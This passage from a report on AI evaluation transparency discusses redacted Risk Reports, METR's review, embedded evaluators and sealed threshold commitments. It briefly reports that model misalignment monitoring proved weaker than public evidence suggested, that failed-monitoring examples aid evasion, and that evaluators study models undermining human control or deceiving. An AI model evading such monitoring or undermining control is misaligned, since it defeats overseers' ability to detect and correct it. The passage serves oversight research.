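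Secret test questions can also contain errors, which are harder to find when outsiders can't read them. People found the errors in MMLU because anyone could read it. An evaluator could let an auditor inspect its questions in private, as judges can with the tax agency's audit-selection formula. It could also give a copy to a second evaluator, who could repeat the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

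An evaluator paid by the company might also write easy questions or test skills the model lacks, which is another reason to pay evaluators from a central fund like the one in Gujarat.

### Who reads Anthropic's private reports

Under confidential disclosure, a company shows sensitive material to a limited group and publishes a shorter version. This keeps the material from attackers and competitors while letting someone other than its authors check it. Anthropic's RSP 3.4 has unusually detailed rules for this.

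At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Limiting the number of readers makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer people to object if the public version is misleading. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the report and a 1 in 100 chance of objecting to a misleading public version. (Both numbers are invented, and the readers are assumed to act independently.)

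| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone objects |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Almost certain |

On these numbers, a company that cuts its readers from 2,000 to 200 avoids most of the leak risk and loses little of the internal check. But the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200. If it picked people who were unlikely to object, the check would be much weaker.

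Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, and at least one executive who can receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

The public gets only a notice of each redaction, usually with a brief reason.

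Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

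The condition about redactions is sensible, since readers of a nearly complete report can judge it for themselves. The condition about capability leaves a large gap. Anthropic could redact most of its evidence about biological weapons without a review, unless it had concluded that the model crossed a threshold for a different capability. The trust can request a review of any report, but that review may stay private.

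In a full review, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They therefore usually comment after the chief executive has approved the report, though Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees it. Reviewers must assess both the argument and the redactions, including whether the company has good reasons for the redactions and whether the missing material matters to any disagreement. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct.

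The trust must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. The rules don't mention ordinary friendships or the hope of future donations from employees, two of the ties Karnofsky described.

### What METR learned from the withheld examples

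METR reviewed parts of the August 2026 Risk Report even though this rule didn't require it, since Anthropic had not yet concluded that any model was highly capable. One part concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic checks for this partly by monitoring its models' behavior inside the company. An appendix to the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes that monitoring in detail.

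After reading the internal version, METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but it credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

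This is good evidence that a redacted report can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. The section on automated research misled readers in the same way, and on both points the public version was more reassuring than the unredacted one.

Two cases from one report don't show that Anthropic hides bad news on purpose, and Anthropic did give METR the examples. Even an honest editor will tend to remove bad news, because examples of failed monitoring are more useful to someone who wants to evade it than examples of successful monitoring. Anthropic could correct for this by stating, next to each redaction, whether the missing material makes the risk look higher or lower.

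METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, so they depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also have redacted or blocked the review, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Even an unused veto can mislead the public, because readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company suppressed an unfavourable one.

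Sometimes the redactions in a published report leave out nothing important, and the reviewer can say so. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR was able to tell readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company gives up almost nothing by allowing such a statement, and readers can put more trust in what they can see.

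A private review can also improve the public version. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public text to reflect an updated review. METR published both the original review and the update so readers could see what had changed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a company doesn't have to rely on a report the company wrote. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, with office space, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way for outsiders to examine safety information the company can't publish, and then report their evidence and conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though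 it can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic compared the METR team to examiners who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three AI research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

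The agreements differ in length and subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. They would look at training, testing and use inside the company, and at whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.

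OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also found that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

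In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained about the scope, saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

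Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they learned of the disagreement within three weeks of the announcement. At Apollo's insistence, OpenAI had agreed to a term that protects this kind of openness by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without such a right, an evaluator who saw very little might have to publish a narrow finding that readers would mistake for a broad one.

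Belfield had suggested another safeguard: before training a model, a company would announce which outside bodies will test it and what resources and how many weeks they will get. People could then compare the plan with what happened. Such a detailed plan might have settled or prevented the argument between Apollo and OpenAI.

The OpenAI pilots mainly concern how models behave, not whether they have crossed a capability threshold. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to what checking a threshold requires, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment.

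### What people can conclude from private evidence

Even when an evaluator has excellent access, the public has to trust its judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Readers could then tell careful evaluators from those friendly to the companies, which they can't do if everyone publishes only a verdict. Cotra accepted that some material has to stay private. For example, when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but didn't publish its prompts.

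Cotra pointed out that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Belfield says that giving commercially sensitive information to the public or a government shouldn't raise competition concerns, but giving it privately to a select group of competitors might. So if a company shares its threshold tests only with evaluators, other developers may never learn how to improve their own.

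One response is to limit what a company may claim on the basis of private evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Who can check the evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim, with qualifications |
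| Nobody outside | Background information, but not that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

The last row would be strict if applied to companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of whether a model can help with weapons as an example of evidence that may be too dangerous even for confidential review. If a company couldn't rely on such tests to declare a model safe, it would have to find evidence it could share or treat the model as dangerous. That may be reasonable where the harm could be catastrophic, but it would restrict some harmless models.

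Authors who don't want to publish their tests could also game the scheme by exaggerating how dangerous the tests are. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore let the confidential panel decide whether the material needs protection. A company that redacts its own report faces no such check unless a reviewer can judge the redactions.

### Delayed publication

Some information, such as a planned release date or a software flaw awaiting a fix, becomes much less sensitive with time. A company can show it to insiders and evaluators immediately and to everyone else later. This avoids most of the harm of publishing it immediately and still lets outsiders check the company's decision afterwards.

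Delayed publication works best with a deadline set in advance. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The maker knows the deadline and can't extend it indefinitely. A company that decides case by case when a result has become harmless can keep postponing the publication of embarrassing results.

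Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to publish their secret mathematics problems by a fixed date, or earlier if the best open models scored above 95 percent. An evaluator could do the same with most retired threshold questions, so that outsiders could eventually check them for mistakes. Questions about making pathogens might never be safe to publish.

The prospect of publication can change people's behaviour even when it is years away. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members then prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The benefit of better preparation seems to have outweighed the harm from conformity. People who judge whether AI models have reached capability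 thresholds might react similarly if they knew their memos would eventually be published.

Delay is more dangerous in AI than in monetary policy because models change so quickly. RSP 3.4 already allows some delay. A Risk Report describes the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard just after the first report's cut-off date, the public might not read about it for about seven months. Outside review adds to the delay. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research 113 days after the date on which that section based its assessment.

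Anthropic's automated-research threshold describes AI progress at twice its normal pace. At that pace, a six-month-old result is out of date by what would normally be a year's progress. A company should therefore immediately publish whether it has concluded that a model crossed the threshold and what it is doing in response, even if it delays some of the evidence.

### Sealed commitments

A company can also prove that it wrote a threshold before knowing the result, without revealing the threshold at the time. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and two years later revealed the Latin sentence it spelled. This protected his claim to the discovery, but the same letters could in principle have spelled something else.

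The modern version uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. It would work like this:

1. The company writes out the full threshold, for example, "We will add safeguards if the model averages 50 or more on version 3 of our virology test."
2. It adds a long random string to the end.
3. It runs the text and the string through a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters, however long the text is.
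4. Before testing the model, it publishes the code somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper.
5. After its decision, it publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the code in the newspaper.

If the company had changed 50 to 60 in the meantime, the code would be completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to find another text that produces the same SHA-256 code.

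The random string stops people from guessing the text. Without it, an outsider could combine 1,000 likely tests with every whole-number cut-off from 0 to 100 to get 101,000 possible sentences. A laptop could calculate the codes for all of them in about a second and see which one matched. If the company adds 128 random ones and zeros, each sentence has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ versions. Trying every version of one sentence would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

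Once the company opens the commitment, readers know that the text existed when the company published the code and that nobody has changed it since. They don't know whether the threshold was sensible, because a company could seal a cut-off of 99 that no model will reach for years. They also don't know whether the company tested the model honestly, because it knew the cut-off all along and could have gamed the test.

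The company could also have sealed several versions by publishing eleven codes in different places, for cut-offs of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. If its model scored 47, it could then open the code for 50 and never mention the others. To prevent this, it could list all its codes on one public register, with one code per model and threshold, and promise in advance to open every one. An auditor would still have to check that the company treated no unlisted version as the real one.

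An outdated hash function makes this trick even easier. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a code that supposedly committed them to a prediction of the next American president. They had prepared twelve documents with different predictions, all of which produced the same code under the hash function MD5, to show that people should stop using it.

A company could refuse to open an embarrassing commitment, or claim to have lost the random string. It could guard against this by leaving a copy with an auditor who must publish it on a set date. Until then, outsiders can't prove that the company has broken its promise, so a sealed threshold does little to make the company act when a model first becomes dangerous.

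No AI developer appears to have sealed a capability threshold in this way. Sealing an ordinary cut-off would have little point, since publishing the number is simpler and does hardly any harm. Sealing would have been more useful for the private list of weapons-related capabilities that Anthropic mentioned in 2025. If the company had published a new code whenever it updated the list, people would know how often the list had changed and whether it was still in use. Anthropic could have shown the list to a government institute instead of the public, and the institute could have confirmed that it matched the code.

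An outside evaluator could seal its questions too. The company wouldn't see them before the test, but it could check afterwards that the evaluator hadn't replaced them with harder ones.

The four arrangements suit different layers of a threshold:

| Layer | Secret questions, public threshold | Confidential disclosure | Delayed publication | Sealed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Public in outline | Specific routes to a weapon go to reviewers or officials | Unsuitable for routes that stay dangerous | Suits a list of dangerous abilities, opened only to an auditor |
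| Wording | Public | Public | No good reason to wait | Possible, but publishing it is better |
| Test | Cut-off public, questions known only to the evaluator | Reviewers can inspect the questions and methods | Safe questions come out once retired | Fixes the questions or cut-off before testing |
| Results | Evaluator publishes the scores | Reviewers see the evidence, the public sees a redacted version | Sensitive details come out on a set date | Little use, since there are no results to seal before the test |
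| Determination and response | Public | Verdict public, some reasons private | Public immediately, with some evidence later | Shows whether the company kept to its plan, but only after it is opened |
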